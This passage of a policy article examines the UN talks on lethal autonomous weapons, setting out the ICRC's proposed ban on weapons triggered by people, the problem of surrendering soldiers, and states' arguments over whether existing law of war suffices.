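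According to the chair, the adopted report requires control and human judgment, describes how people exercise them and lists measures for doing so. Austria complained to a meeting in September that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, with important paragraphs deleted, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch takes a similar view in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) but considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

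Any final instrument is unlikely to contain a figure like ARI's. Even the Red Cross, which wants strict rules, told the experts that the measures set no maximum time or area and that their details would vary from case to case.

### The case for banning attacks on people

In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross's (ICRC) *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target description represents people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violating the law of war. Its concern is for civilians and for soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering.

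Surrender is the clearest example of why review time matters in these engagements. A soldier can raise his hands at any moment, and he is protected from attack once he does. No review of the mission plan before launch, however long, can rule that out. Someone has to see him and stop the weapon within seconds, and nobody can do that if the drone has no link.

The paper also warns that police forces could adopt these weapons and armed groups could acquire them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asks for a broader prohibition that covers any system that inherently lacks meaningful human control.

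Armies can object that artillery also kills soldiers who are about to surrender, and that nobody can recall a shell. If a commander knows that only enemy soldiers occupy a trench, a small drone may do less harm around it than a barrage would. The objection is serious when a drone strikes within a minute of its last check. It weakens as the search gets longer, because more soldiers will have been wounded or tried to surrender by the time the drone finds them, and the software may treat them all as infantry.

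Even under a ban on targeting people, a drone that attacks trucks could kill a family inside one. To prevent this, the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects can lose their military status, and the ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The armoured vehicle in the Swedish trial would still be a permitted target, but an ordinary supply truck would not be unless a person chose it. This would restrict Ukraine's use of its Hornet drones, whose targets include supply trucks.

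Neither proposal would do much about ordinary terminal guidance, where the pilot has already selected the target. A soldier who surrendered after the pilot had locked on and lost the link to the drone would be in the same danger as before.

### The case that existing law is enough

The US and Russia, among others, argue that existing laws are enough, ThePrint reported in March 2026. Israel gave the most detailed version of this argument in September. It said the law of war requires a lawful result but doesn't prescribe how an army decides on its actions. On this view, people can exercise judgment when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan the mission and switch it on. Requiring a separate human decision about each use would therefore add a duty that the law doesn't contain. Turkey stated for the record that the words "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard, according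 to the United Nations.

This argument has some merit. The law already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that can't distinguish them from soldiers. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, the people who chose the target broke that law, and a new rule about autonomy would have added little. A fixed minimum time for review could also do harm in air defence, as Singapore's example suggests.

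The argument is weaker as a guide to building weapons. A manufacturer can't determine from a duty to reach a lawful result whether to fit a recall link, and an army can't determine from it how many targets one reviewer can handle. Norway pointed out that existing law already requires constant care during an attack, which means looking again when circumstances change. It inferred that a decision before activation is only sometimes enough. Israel listed measures taken before use as a way of complying. The two states were interpreting the same body of law, but they came to different conclusions about whether anyone must be able to stop a weapon after launch. Austria wants a treaty partly to prevent such differences.

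According to the United Nations, Russia also told the September meeting that human control over these weapons is important for complying with the law, and that each state should choose what form that control takes. Two months earlier, by the Ukrainian account, Russian forces had sent drones without antennas to attack propane tanks in a city. Russia's position in Geneva would allow it to describe the choice of petrol station as a form of human control.
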